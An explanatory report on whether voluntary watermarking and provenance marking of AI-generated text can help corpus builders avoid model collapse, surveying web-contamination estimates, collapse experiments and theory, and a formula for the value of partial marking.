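# Can voluntary marking of AI-generated content protect future training data?

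## What is entering web training data, and what would marking change?

Large language models learn to write from very large collections of text, and the public web is the biggest source. People had written nearly all of the web's text until late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Other companies followed, and web publishers began to post generated text, which an AI model writes, and AI-edited text, which a person writes and a model revises. Developers who collect web pages to train new models now also collect the output of earlier ones.

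Model collapse is the loss of quality or diversity that can occur when developers train models on the output of earlier models. Researchers define the term in several conflicting ways, which is one reason they disagree about how serious the danger is.

One proposed defence is for developers to mark what their systems generate, which means adding any machine-readable sign that the content came from an AI system. Whoever builds the next training set could then find the marked items and leave them out. How much this would help depends on how training sets are built and how much generated text they already contain.

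### From crawl to corpus

A web corpus is a very large training set built from crawled web pages. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers. Many others start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that saves a snapshot of publicly accessible pages about once a month. Developers tend to keep their methods secret, so the process of building a corpus is easiest to follow in an open dataset, FineWeb, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets*.

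They began with 96 Common Crawl snapshots and extracted each page's main text, dropping menus and other boilerplate. Next they removed adult sites with a blocklist, kept only pages that a language-identification program scored as English, and used rules to filter out low-quality and repetitive text. That left about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Then they removed duplicates within each snapshot, keeping one document from each group that was at least 75% similar, which cut the total to 20 trillion. Further filters, some adapted from an older dataset, produced a finished corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

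None of these steps checks who or what wrote a page. Each targets a particular defect, such as keyword lists, text in the wrong language or duplicate text. A generated article usually has none of these defects, because it consists of complete, punctuated English paragraphs that no other page repeats word for word.

In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) give some idea of how much generated text passes a quality filter that other researchers wrote for language-model training data. They filtered English pages, then applied a classifier, software that estimates from style whether a text is generated, to 15 pages from each site. Of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026, 20.9% consisted mostly of generated text, up from 2.0% in late 2022. In testing, their method mislabelled only 0.12% of human-written sites. They regard 20.9% as a lower bound because their inexpensive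 classifier misses text from the newest models.

Putting such a site online takes little work. Some commercial website builders write every page from a blog title and a one-sentence summary of each post, which the owner supplies. A study by He and Govindan found that such sites sell goods or services more often than other sites do, and that they seem to earn their money from one-off visits. Their owners have no particular reason to consider how crawlers will later use the text, or to preserve any mark in it.

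### How much of the web is generated

The broadest measurement so far is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, October 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dated January 2019 to August 2026. The study sorted web domains into six tiers by how many well-linked sites link to them, and sampled from every tier so that the few heavily linked domains would not be lost among millions of obscure ones. It counted only pages with at least 500 characters of extracted text, about 80 English words, because classifiers are unreliable on much shorter text.

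A raw count of flagged pages would mislead, because classifiers flag some human writing and miss some generated text. The team estimated the false alarm rate from the 30 snapshots taken before January 2022, when the web held so little generated text that nearly every flag had to be wrong. Their main classifier, an open model from the company Pangram, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages in those snapshots. They estimated the miss rate from collections of text of known origin. On one benchmark, the Pangram model caught 72% of fully generated English passages, and on non-English text it caught only 36%.

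With both error rates in hand, simple algebra recovers the true share. If a classifier catches a fraction s of generated pages and wrongly flags a fraction w of human ones, and the true share of generated pages is p, then the flagged share is f = s·p + w·(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (f − w) / (s − w).

Suppose the classifier flags 20% of a set of pages, with s at 0.72 and w at 0.045. The true share is then 0.155 / 0.675, or about 23%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this formula, a statistical model that estimates the error rates and the true share together and allows for language, page length, type of domain and tier. They also ran a second classifier, Binoculars, on pages containing English. It works on a different principle, so its false alarms are unrelated to those of the Pangram model. But it performed close to chance on ordinary web pages, and the estimates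 rely mainly on Pangram.

In August 2026, 23.6% of pages contained generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 11.6% in the best-connected tier, about 900 domains that include Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and the European Union, and 27.5% in the least connected tier, which includes small businesses, local clubs and personal sites. The two least connected tiers hold about 70% of pages and account for nearly four-fifths of the growth. Among English-only pages the share was 32.8%, compared with 17.0% among pages with no English.

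These are shares of pages, but a training set consists of words. A page written entirely by a model counts the same as a page where a model tidied a person's draft. The share of words could be higher, because long pages were about twice as likely as short ones to contain generated or AI-edited text, or lower, because AI-edited pages also contain human sentences. The team also measured the crawl before any developer's own filtering. An English corpus would start with closer to a third of pages than a quarter. Quality filters would then change that share by an amount nobody has published, though He and Govindan's result suggests they would leave much of the generated text in place.

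The estimated share is also less certain than its narrow interval suggests. A classifier may flag more pages in 2026 than in 2021 because the web holds more generated text, or because the classifier has become worse at recognising how people now write, and the flags alone cannot distinguish the two. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. The 15 versions of their model that made this assumption and let the share change over time gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no shift gave 27.7%, though it fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the false-alarm rate vary freely, the estimates ranged from 9% to 22%, and the share fell in the most recent period. The published level and acceleration therefore both depend on the assumption that the error rates shifted only once.

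### Old pages and new ones

Studies of newly published pages give higher numbers. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English-language sites monthly from August 2022 to May 2025, using the earliest copy of each page in the Internet Archive. They ran the longest paragraph of each page through a commercial Pangram classifier and did not correct for its errors. By mid-2025, they found generated or AI-assisted text on about 35% of new sites. The growth rate that Visokay and colleagues report implies a share of roughly 14% across all pages at that time.

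Most of that gap comes from what each team counted. A Common Crawl snapshot holds whatever the crawler finds that month, including pages published long before ChatGPT, while Dolezal and colleagues looked only at new pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports both measurements. In a random sample of 10,000 English pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages that went online after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%. The two numbers would be consistent if about three in ten pages in the snapshot were newer than ChatGPT. This is a rough estimate because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, according to Pew's methodology notes, and dated pages may not be typical.

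Pew's 10% is still far below the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues report for English-only pages a month later, although both teams used the same open classifier. Pew did not correct for missed text or exclude very short pages. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their classifier would have flagged 13% to 19% of pages if they had kept every English capture and skipped text extraction, which still leaves a smaller gap. The teams' different cut-offs for the classifier probably explain the rest, because Pew's version flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT and so was likely to miss more generated pages too.

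The evidence for the upward trend is firmer than the evidence for the level. Pew reran more than 62,000 pages through Pangram's commercial classifier, which flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT, and found the same steady rise. A growing number of false positives is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase.

*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the search-marketing firm Graphite, estimates that 50% of new online articles are primarily AI-generated. That share rose to 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near half since early 2025. The sample was 55,400 English-language articles and listicles, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The generated share of the whole web can keep growing even if the share of new articles has levelled off. This is because a larger proportion of new pages are generated than of existing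 pages, which are still mostly older and human-written.

The share of new pages that contain AI-generated content matters more to corpus builders every year. The stock of pages from before 2022 is fixed, so models can learn about recent events, software or slang only from newer pages. The evidence suggests this share is a third or more.

### Marks and classifiers

Every measurement above relies on a classifier. Dolezal and colleagues note that their collection of texts had no watermark they could check. Marks would replace an estimate based on style with a sign the developer added deliberately. These marks come in two main forms.

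A watermark is a statistical pattern that the developer's system places in the content itself while generating it. Readers do not notice it, but software that knows the pattern can test for it. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024), a Brookings Institution guide, points out that a developer can build a detector only for its own watermark. A corpus builder who wanted to detect the output of ten companies would need ten working detectors, or an agreement among the companies to share one.

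Signed metadata is a record of origin, attached to a file and cryptographically signed so that others can detect tampering. The best-known version is the C2PA standard, which companies market as Content Credentials. The record can name the tool that made an image and list later edits. The file stores this record separately from the content, so copying a paragraph from the file into a web page does not copy the record.

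A classifier doesn't need a mark. It looks for differences in word choice and sentence structure between human and generated writing. It needs nothing from the developer whose model produced the text, so a corpus builder can run it on any page. But it sometimes mistakes human writing for generated writing and the reverse, as the corrections above show, and it makes more errors on short passages and in languages other than English.

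### The chain from mark to better model

Marking improves a later model only if four conditions are met in order. The developer must mark what its system generates. The mark must survive while people copy, edit and publish the content and a crawler collects it. The corpus builder must be able to read the mark, and removing the marked items must produce a better model than keeping them.

Different people control each of these stages. The developer decides whether to mark. Website owners and platforms, most of whom have never heard of the corpus, determine whether the mark lasts. The corpus builder may need a competitor's detector to read it. The fractions that get through the first three stages multiply, so strong performance at one stage cannot make up for weak performance at another. Suppose, for illustration, that developers marked 60% of generated text, 70% of those marks survived, and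 a builder could read 80% of the survivors. The filter would then catch 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%, of the generated text on the web. The other 66% is the miss rate, the fraction of generated items that a filter fails to catch.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, limit the first stage because the developer no longer controls what they generate. Srinivasan concludes that watermarking can realistically aim to identify most of the content from popular models, though a determined person can get around it. Such evasion matters less for training data than for fraud or forgery, because few publishers have any motive to sneak text past a training filter. Corpus builders therefore have more reason to worry about text that was never marked, or that lost its mark in ordinary editing, than about deliberate evasion.

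The last stage is easy to get wrong. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all their snapshots at once, the data shrank to 4 trillion tokens and benchmark scores barely improved over no deduplication. They had expected this to give better models than removing duplicates within each snapshot. It deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, and in one they examined, the remaining text was worse than the deleted text. Filtering out generated text could also have unexpected results. Dolezal and colleagues found that generated and AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written sites were, which is a reason to filter them. But they found no significant evidence that the spread of generated text had made the web less accurate, and deleting all of it would also delete whatever was useful in it.

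Three kinds of arrangement can govern the first stage. First, developers can mark content because they want to or have promised to, and can stop. The commitments that the White House secured from major AI companies in 2023 were of this kind, and their stated purpose was to let users know when content was AI-generated. Srinivasan's account also includes clean training data, at the end of a long list of motives that starts with spam and scams. Second, the law can require marking, as the EU's AI Act does. Third, a voluntary code can help developers comply with a law. The EU's Code of Practice of June 2026 sets out ways to meet the AI Act's marking duty. Signing the code is optional, but developers that don't sign must still meet the duty by other means.

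## Does generated text in the mix make later models worse?

Researchers have mostly studied this question with small models and simple mathematical approximations, and their findings range from inevitable collapse to no effect. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether human-written data stays in the training set and whether people keep adding to it.

### Nine generations of a small model

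*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. The team started with OPT-125m, an open model from Meta with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is much smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further, on wikitext2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. Then they split that collection into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced a generated dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, had it generate another, and continued for nine generations. They repeated the whole experiment five times with different random seeds.

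They measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text, which is how uncertain a model is about each next token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 34 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning on the real text and 34 after. Later models fine-tuned only on generated text did worse by 20 to 28 points. When each generation's training data also included a random 10% of the original text, the decline was minor.

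The generated text deteriorated more visibly than the scores. Given a passage about who designed medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Small language models often repeat themselves like this, so the team tried penalising repetition. That made the results worse, doubling perplexity.

Two choices in this setup made a decline likely. In the main version, no model after the first saw any of the original text. The team also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so passes over unusual ones. A web corpus differs on both counts, since it keeps old human-written pages and its generated text comes from many systems with many settings. Shumailov and colleagues nevertheless concluded that developers will need continued access to text that people wrote, and that one way to secure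 it is for companies to share information about which content came from their models.

### Why rare material goes first

Shumailov and colleagues trace the decline to several kinds of error, including those from models too simple to represent the data and from training procedures that miss the best fit. The most basic is sampling error, which would cause losses even if every model were perfect.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences, of which 900 concern a few common subjects and the other 100 each concern a different rare subject. A perfect model learns the exact proportions and writes 1,000 new sentences at random. Each new sentence has a 1-in-1,000 chance of concerning any particular rare subject, so the chance that none of them does is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. Around 37 of the 100 rare subjects will therefore be missing from the new sentences, even though the model made no mistake. A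 later model trained only on those sentences can't learn the missing subjects.

About 47 rare subjects remain after two generations, 27 after five and 17 after nine. Rare subjects as a group still fill about 100 sentences on average, but those sentences now cover 17 subjects instead of 100, a loss that checking only the overall mix would miss. With enough generations the common subjects disappear too, and Shumailov and colleagues prove that such a chain must end with a single item repeated forever.

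If the original 1,000 sentences stay in the corpus, though, no subject can disappear, because each one keeps at least its own sentence.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested that difference. They trained four small language models, from 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset of the same size. In one version, the new stories replaced the old ones as training data for the next model. In the other, the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier data.

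With replacement, error on held-out stories rose with each generation at every model size. By the eighth generation, the largest model was producing made-up words such as "possibilitant". With accumulation, error stayed level or fell. Accumulation also gives later models more text, which might have explained the result, so the team ran a control that made each new, fully generated dataset as large as the accumulated one. Error still rose, though more slowly, so keeping the old data was what prevented the increase.

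There are two reasons for caution. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" text in this experiment was the output of much stronger models. The result was also weaker for images. When the team trained image generators on photographs of faces, error rose gradually even with accumulation, and the generated faces lost minor details such as glasses.

A simple mathematical model shows why accumulation helps. In linear regression, a learner estimates a rule with d unknown numbers from T noisy examples, where σ² is the size of the noise. Suppose each fitted rule then labels T new examples, with fresh noise, for its successor. If data are replaced, the error of the nth rule is

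E = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n.

If data accumulate, it is

E = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. By the tenth generation, replacement has multiplied the error by 10 and accumulation by only 1.55. Accumulation adds less error because the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. The error is squared, so the batch's noise adds only 1/i² as much as it would undiluted.

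Although the error stays bounded, the additional data don't reduce it. The tenth rule has ten times as many examples as the first, but its error is 55% higher. Ten times as many human examples would have cut the error to about a tenth. In this setup, generated data contribute nothing useful, and accumulation only limits the harm they do.

### An error that stops falling

Developers keep enlarging their training sets because more data has reliably produced better models. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked whether more data still produces better models when a fixed proportion of it is AI-generated.

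They also used linear regression, but with a single mixed dataset instead of a chain of generations. Call the human share h, the fraction of the n examples that people produced. The rest carry labels from a rule that is slightly wrong, and c² measures how wrong it is. When n is much larger than d, the error is approximately

E ≈ σ²d/n + (1 − h)²c².

The first term is ordinary error, which shrinks as data grow. The second term does not contain n, so more data do not reduce it. For example, if σ² and c² are both 1 and 1% of the data are generated, the second term is 0.0001, and the two terms are equal at 10,000 examples per unknown number. Well below that point the contamination hardly matters, and well above it extra data bring almost no improvement. If 20% of the data are generated, the second term is 0.04, and the two terms are equal at 25 examples per unknown.

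This result is the source of the often-repeated claim that 1% of generated data can cause collapse. It means that a model eventually stops improving, though it may still be very good. The remaining error depends on the square of the generated share, so removing half of a small amount of generated data would cut that error to about a quarter. Giving generated examples less weight helps only up to a point, because with enough data the best weight for them is close to zero.

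The evidence from language models is more limited. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on simple stories, used it to generate more, and mixed the original and generated stories in different proportions. Moderate amounts of generated text slowed the improvement that came with extra data. The team expected the improvement to plateau eventually, but they did not see this in the experiment.

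The disagreement with Gerstgrasser's team comes from different assumptions about the errors in generated data. In the accumulating chain, each fitted rule has its own random errors, which shrink as the batches get larger. In the single mixture, all the generated data share the same error, which stays the same size however much data arrives. Text on the web probably contains both kinds, since different companies' models make different factual mistakes but may have similar habits of style.

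### Eight meanings of one term

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, sometimes several in the same paper. They also forecast what will happen to future models under most of these definitions, assuming that generated text accumulates online alongside human text.

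| What researchers call collapse | What has to happen | Forecast by Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic error | Quality on real data drops fast and badly | Not expected |
| Any extra error | Quality is at all worse than with human data alone | None given |
| Unlimited error | Error keeps growing with each generation | Not expected |
| Vanishing variety | Output shrinks towards a single answer | Too slow to be a present threat |
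| Changed scaling | Extra data bring a different improvement than before | Possible, size unknown |
| Lost or blurred categories | A whole type of real data disappears or merges with another | Some loss, amount unknown |
| Lost rare data | Models handle common cases and fail on unusual ones | Some loss, amount unknown |
| Invented data | Models produce things that real data do not contain | None given |

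The same result can count as collapse under one of these definitions but not another. In 2023 Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator repeatedly with generated pictures added to the data. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser's team looked at the same figure and judged that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising. In an early version of the *Nature* study, perplexity rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level, which is collapse under the definition based on invented data but not under the one based on unlimited error.

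Timescale also causes confusion, because rare material disappears much sooner than total collapse occurs. In the sampling example above, total collapse to a single item is certain, but the expected wait grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that with around a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed collapse beginning. In the 1,000-sentence example, however, 83 of the 100 rare subjects were gone after nine generations, long before the common ones were in danger. Text in a minority language or about an obscure disease could therefore be lost long before total collapse.

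Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo co-wrote this position paper and also worked on the accumulation experiments, so its forecast is not independent of that work. They are probably right that the most alarming studies rely on the unrealistic assumption that human-written web text is discarded after a model is trained.

### When later models keep improving

Keeping old data does not guarantee that later models won't get worse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) analyses maximum likelihood, the principle behind standard language-model training, which picks the parameters that make the training data most probable. In the paper's setup, training starts with a batch of human data and each round adds an equal batch of generated data, so the human share falls towards zero. If the mathematical description of the model is smooth enough, every later model stays close to the true distribution.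 How close depends on the batch size and hardly at all on the number of rounds.

Barzilai and Shamir also built cases that violate those conditions. In one, the first model is excellent and the second fails with substantial probability, even though all the original data remain in the training set. They think neural networks mostly meet the smoothness conditions, at least approximately, but that is a judgement about real systems and not part of the proof.

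On the real web, people also keep writing. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, therefore studied a chain in which each round adds fresh human data as well as generated data, and everything accumulates. Let h now be the human share of each round's additions. Let r be the speed at which the learner would improve on human data alone, so that its error would fall in proportion to t^(−r) after t rounds. They prove that with generated data in the mix, error falls at least as fast as

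t^(−min(r, h)),

apart from a small correction when r and h are equal. The error still heads to zero for any h above zero. The price of contamination is time, and only when h is smaller than r.

For example, if r = 0.5, a common speed in statistics, halving the error takes four times as many rounds. That is still true when people produce 65% of each round's additions. When they produce 25%, it takes 16 times as many rounds, and when they produce 10%, about 1,000 times as many.

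Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) find the same threshold by a different method in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, a Google Research study. Their learner estimates an average by pooling all the data it has seen. As long as at least half of each round's data are human, it improves about as fast as it would on clean data. Below half, it slows exactly as Wang's formula predicts for r = 0.5. With no new human data, its error levels off at π²/6 times the error from a single clean round, the same constant as in the accumulating regression.

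Amin and colleagues then tried a harder case, in which the learner must find the point on a line where the answer changes from no to yes. Standard training picks the boundary that disagrees with the fewest examples. Once more than half of each round's labels come from earlier models, this can stall at a wrong boundary however many rounds follow. Between the wrong boundary and the right one, labels that repeat the old mistake outnumber correct ones, so the wrong boundary fits the data best. They designed other learning methods that find the right boundary at any level of contamination, but did not consider how much computation these methods need.

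Wang's theorem rules out such a stall by assuming a learner that can reproduce any blend of human and generated data. Even a minority of human data then always moves the result a little towards the truth, whereas a learner that must choose one boundary follows the majority. Language models predict probabilities, so they are more like the blending learner. But people and companies often run them with settings that favour the most probable words, so the output follows the majority more often. Gerstgrasser's team saw this effect in their replacement experiment, where error rose faster when models wrote with less randomness.

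Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds, setting the human share in each round at 0%, 10% or 100%. With no human text, the variety of the output fell almost to nothing. With 10%, variety held up and the model kept getting better at predicting real text. This test was easier than training a new model from scratch, because the same model carried on learning from round to round. The team also acknowledges that their theorem does not cover the training objective that language models normally use. Still, the result agrees with the milder decline that Shumailov's team found when they kept 10% of the original text. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), a simpler statistical analysis, finds that training on generated data alone always leads to collapse. Even with human data present, staying close to the original depends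 on carefully choosing how much generated data to add.

### Tests on web text

In all these experiments, researchers control which examples are generated. In a web corpus, they don't know which text is generated, and that text comes from many models, prompts and editors. The closest test of these conditions comes from Barbaro, Dyka and Palumbo, who pretrained language models, meaning they trained them from scratch on a general corpus, using text from FineWeb. They ran a classifier from UncovAI over the text and compared three versions of the dataset. One kept the generated text, one left it out, and one left out part of the human text instead. The third version helps separate the effect of what they removed from the effect of having less data.

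They report that the generated text seemed to make models less capable, and that a model trained on less text, all of it human, did better. But Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb, says in an article about generating training data that its team found no degradation from the AI-written text that occurs naturally in the corpus. The company also makes and releases generated training data, so it has some stake in the answer.

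The two findings are hard to reconcile, but FineWeb is a weak test of the effect because probably only about 1% of its pages contain generated or AI-edited text. The 96 snapshots in the original release date from mid-2024 at the latest. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues measured imply that roughly 8% of pages crawled in mid-2024 contained such text. At about one snapshot a month, no more than 20 of the 96 can be newer than ChatGPT.

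At that level, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of human pages removes about as many human pages as generated ones. If Barbaro and colleagues sampled evenly from the corpus, much of what they took out may have been human text that resembles machine text, such as formulaic marketing copy. Removing such text could improve a model regardless of who wrote it. This would be less of a problem in a corpus of only recent pages.

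Hugging Face's null result also has limits. Penedo and colleagues note that they ran most of their FineWeb experiments at a small scale and evaluated models only on academic benchmarks. These benchmarks mostly cover well-documented subjects, so models trained on generated text could have lost a good deal of rare knowledge without any change in their scores.

### Text that developers generate on purpose

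Developers also add generated text to their training sets deliberately, and there is strong evidence that this helps. One of the two main methods is to have a large model write new material from prompts, such as the textbook chapters Microsoft generated for its Phi models. The other is to have a smaller, cheaper model rewrite existing web pages in a clearer style, which keeps the information that people put there. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters have outperformed much larger ones after training on a mix of text generated for training and ordinary web text.

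In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters, on as many as 200 billion tokens, with different mixtures of web text, rewritten text and generated textbooks. Models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rewritten text was around 30%.

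This 30% is close to the share of English pages that already contain generated or AI-edited text, but the two mixtures are very different. The developers started with human text, chose the source, the instructions and the model that did the rewriting, and knew exactly which documents were generated. A 2026 study, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, examines the choice of prompt, generating model and source text. Corpus builders don't make those choices for generated text they collect from the web, such as the pages a small firm fills from a template.

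So the effect of a given proportion of generated text varies. Dohmatob's formula allows for this, because if generated text differs very little from good human text, c² is small and even a large share does almost no harm. Marks would therefore let a model builder do more than delete generated pages. The builder could keep the good ones and set their share of the training data, which is impossible when they are unlabelled.

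### Harms other than collapse

A later model can get worse in ways that barely change its average error score. One is a loss of variety, of the kind Dolezal and colleagues measured on generated sites. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, a news report on their study, describes a second significant finding, that AI text has an artificially cheerful tone. If most models share that tone, accumulating data does not dilute the mistake, and a corpus with more of it would teach the next model to be a little more cheerful. Shumailov and colleagues point out that unusual cases often concern marginalised groups, so loss of variety also affects some people more than others.

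Generated text can also pass errors on to later models. Wang and colleagues show that if the supply of human data has a constant bias, successive models converge on the biased picture instead of the truth. In their analysis, the damage is reversible if new human data improve over time. Generated text can add to such a bias unnoticed, for example when someone publishes a chatbot's wrong answer under their own name and a crawler collects it as human writing.

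Generated data can also pass on traits unrelated to their visible content, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) summarises the experiment. Cloud and colleagues gave one copy of a base model a preference for owls, had it generate data unrelated to owls, and filtered the data for correct formatting. When they fine-tuned another copy of the base model on the data, it acquired the preference too.

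A filter based on meaning cannot stop this, because nothing in the data is about owls, but a mark that identifies the source could. However, the effect did not appear when the two models came from different base models. The experiment therefore does not show that chatbots are passing their preferences to each other through the web, since a developer who trains a new model from scratch on web text is not fine-tuning a copy of the model that wrote the data. The risk is clearer when a company trains on its own models' output, but then the company already knows where the data came from.

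### How large the harm is today

A sudden failure of future models is unlikely. Models failed this way in experiments that removed human data, but small models stayed stable when only 10% of the text in each round was human-written. Developers have no reason to remove human data, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading companies already hold large collections from the time when people wrote nearly everything online.

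Slower progress is more plausible. The theory suggests that progress depends on the human share of newly added data. The estimates for new sites and articles would mean that people produce between half and two-thirds of what each new crawl adds, which is close to the one-half threshold below which the simplest learners start to slow down. But that threshold comes from the task of estimating an average, and nobody has shown that it applies to large language models. If theirs is lower, they could train on a larger share of generated text before slowing down. Generated text is also improving, which reduces the harm from any given share, and some of it may be useful.

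Existing collections cannot prevent damage to knowledge that is both recent and rare. A model can learn about the French Revolution from old books, and about a major election in 2026 from thousands of human reports. But a change to a little-used piece of software may have three human descriptions and thirty generated pages that paraphrase them, with mistakes. The generated pages add no new evidence, but they outnumber the human ones. This is the loss we would expect from the sampling example, and ordinary benchmarks are badly suited to detecting it.

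Measuring the effect directly would require a reliable way to identify generated text. Researchers could then train the same large model on a 2026 crawl with and without that text, and test both versions on obscure recent subjects. Until someone does this, the evidence points to a modest harm today that is probably growing. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that there is still a case for acting early, because poor generated text could hold back later progress if too much of it accumulates online.

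## How much generated text must be caught for filtering to help?

How much a mark-based filter helps depends on the share of generated text it misses and the share of the corpus written by people. *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation* (Kanabar and Gastpar, 2026) derives this relationship for a simple kind of learner.

### The value of an unlabelled item

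Their learner estimates how often each item on a fixed list, such as a list of words or sentence topics, occurs in human writing. It publishes a first estimate from a batch of purely human items. In every later batch, each item comes from people with probability h, the human share, and is otherwise drawn at random from the learner's latest estimate. The learner keeps all its batches and publishes a new estimate after each one.

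Kanabar and Gastpar measure error as the squared distance between the estimated and true frequencies, in the case where the true frequencies are hardest to estimate. With n independent human items, this error falls in proportion to 1/n. The effective sample size of a mixed batch is the number of independent human items that would give the same error.

*Model non-collapse*, an earlier paper by Kanabar and Gastpar (2025), covers the two extremes. If perfect marks identify every generated item, the learner can drop those items, and a batch of n items is worth about nh, or h per item. If there are no marks and the learner knows nothing about individual items, the batch is worth about nh², or h² per item.

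The square arises because the learner has to subtract its own output and then divide by h, the human-written share of the batch. Suppose 5% of human sentences concern some subject, the learner's last estimate was 4%, and people wrote a tenth of the new batch. The subject should then fill 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 4%, or 4.1%, of the batch. The learner can calculate that its own output accounts for 3.6 points of this. It subtracts them, divides the remaining 0.5 points by 0.1, and gets the right answer, 5%. But if chance had put the subject at 4.2% of the batch, the result would have been 6%. Dividing by h multiplies random errors by 1/h and squared errors by 1/h², so the batch is as informative as a human-written batch h² times its size.

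As long as the human share h stays above a fixed floor, missing labels increase the error by at most a constant factor, which a builder can offset with more data. At h = 0.75, a batch one-third larger is enough. As h falls towards zero, the ratio of the error without labels to the error with them grows without limit. In one example, the supply of human items grows steadily but the supply of generated items grows faster. If h falls to 0.1 by the hundredth round, that ratio is roughly ten by then.

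### Adding an imperfect detector

The 2026 paper adds a detector that gives a reading for each item, which can be a yes or no, or a degree of confidence. The learner knows how often human and generated items produce each reading. Sorting a batch by reading splits it into smaller mixed batches, each with its own human share. The earlier result applies to each smaller batch, so its value is its size multiplied by the square of its human share. The value of the whole batch is the sum of these values.

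Take marks that never appear on human text. Everything in the marked pile is generated, so that pile is worth nothing. The unmarked pile holds all the human items, h, and the generated items that the detector missed, (1 − h)e, where e is the miss rate. Its size is h + (1 − h)e and its human share is h divided by that size. The value per item of the original batch is therefore

value = h² / (h + (1 − h)e).

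Kanabar and Gastpar's theorems give the same answer. In them, a detector multiplies h² by 1 + χ², where χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the detector's readings for human items differ from its readings for the whole batch. This multiplier is at most 1/(h + e − he), and it reaches that bound when the detector never flags human text. At the bound, the product is h when e = 0, as with perfect marks, and h² when e = 1, as with no marks.

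In the formula, h/(h + (1 − h)e) is the human share of the filtered corpus, so the value is h multiplied by that share. A filter that leaves a corpus 84% human therefore provides 84% of the value that perfect marks would.

### A worked example

This example uses somewhat better rates than the first section's illustration. Developers still mark 60% of generated text, but 80% of the marks survive and the detector finds 90% of those. The filter then catches 43% of generated text, so e is 0.57. The table gives the value per item for four human shares. The loss is the difference in value between no marks and perfect marks.

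| Human share h | No marks | 43% caught | Perfect marks | Part of the loss recovered | Catch rate needed for 90% of the perfect value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 36% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 28% | 89% |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.092 | 0.25 | 16% | 96% |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.100 | 7% | 99% |

The first row is close to today's whole web by page count, according to Visokay and colleagues' estimate. But the formula applies to each new batch separately, and the human share of newly published pages is already closer to the second row. The whole web would reach that row around the end of 2029 if the share of generated text kept growing by 8 percentage points a year.

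Partial marking therefore helps modestly while people write most of the text. It becomes nearly useless when they write little of it, because the generated items the filter misses then far outnumber the human ones. In the last row, the filter removes 43% of the generated text, but the remaining corpus is still only 16% human.

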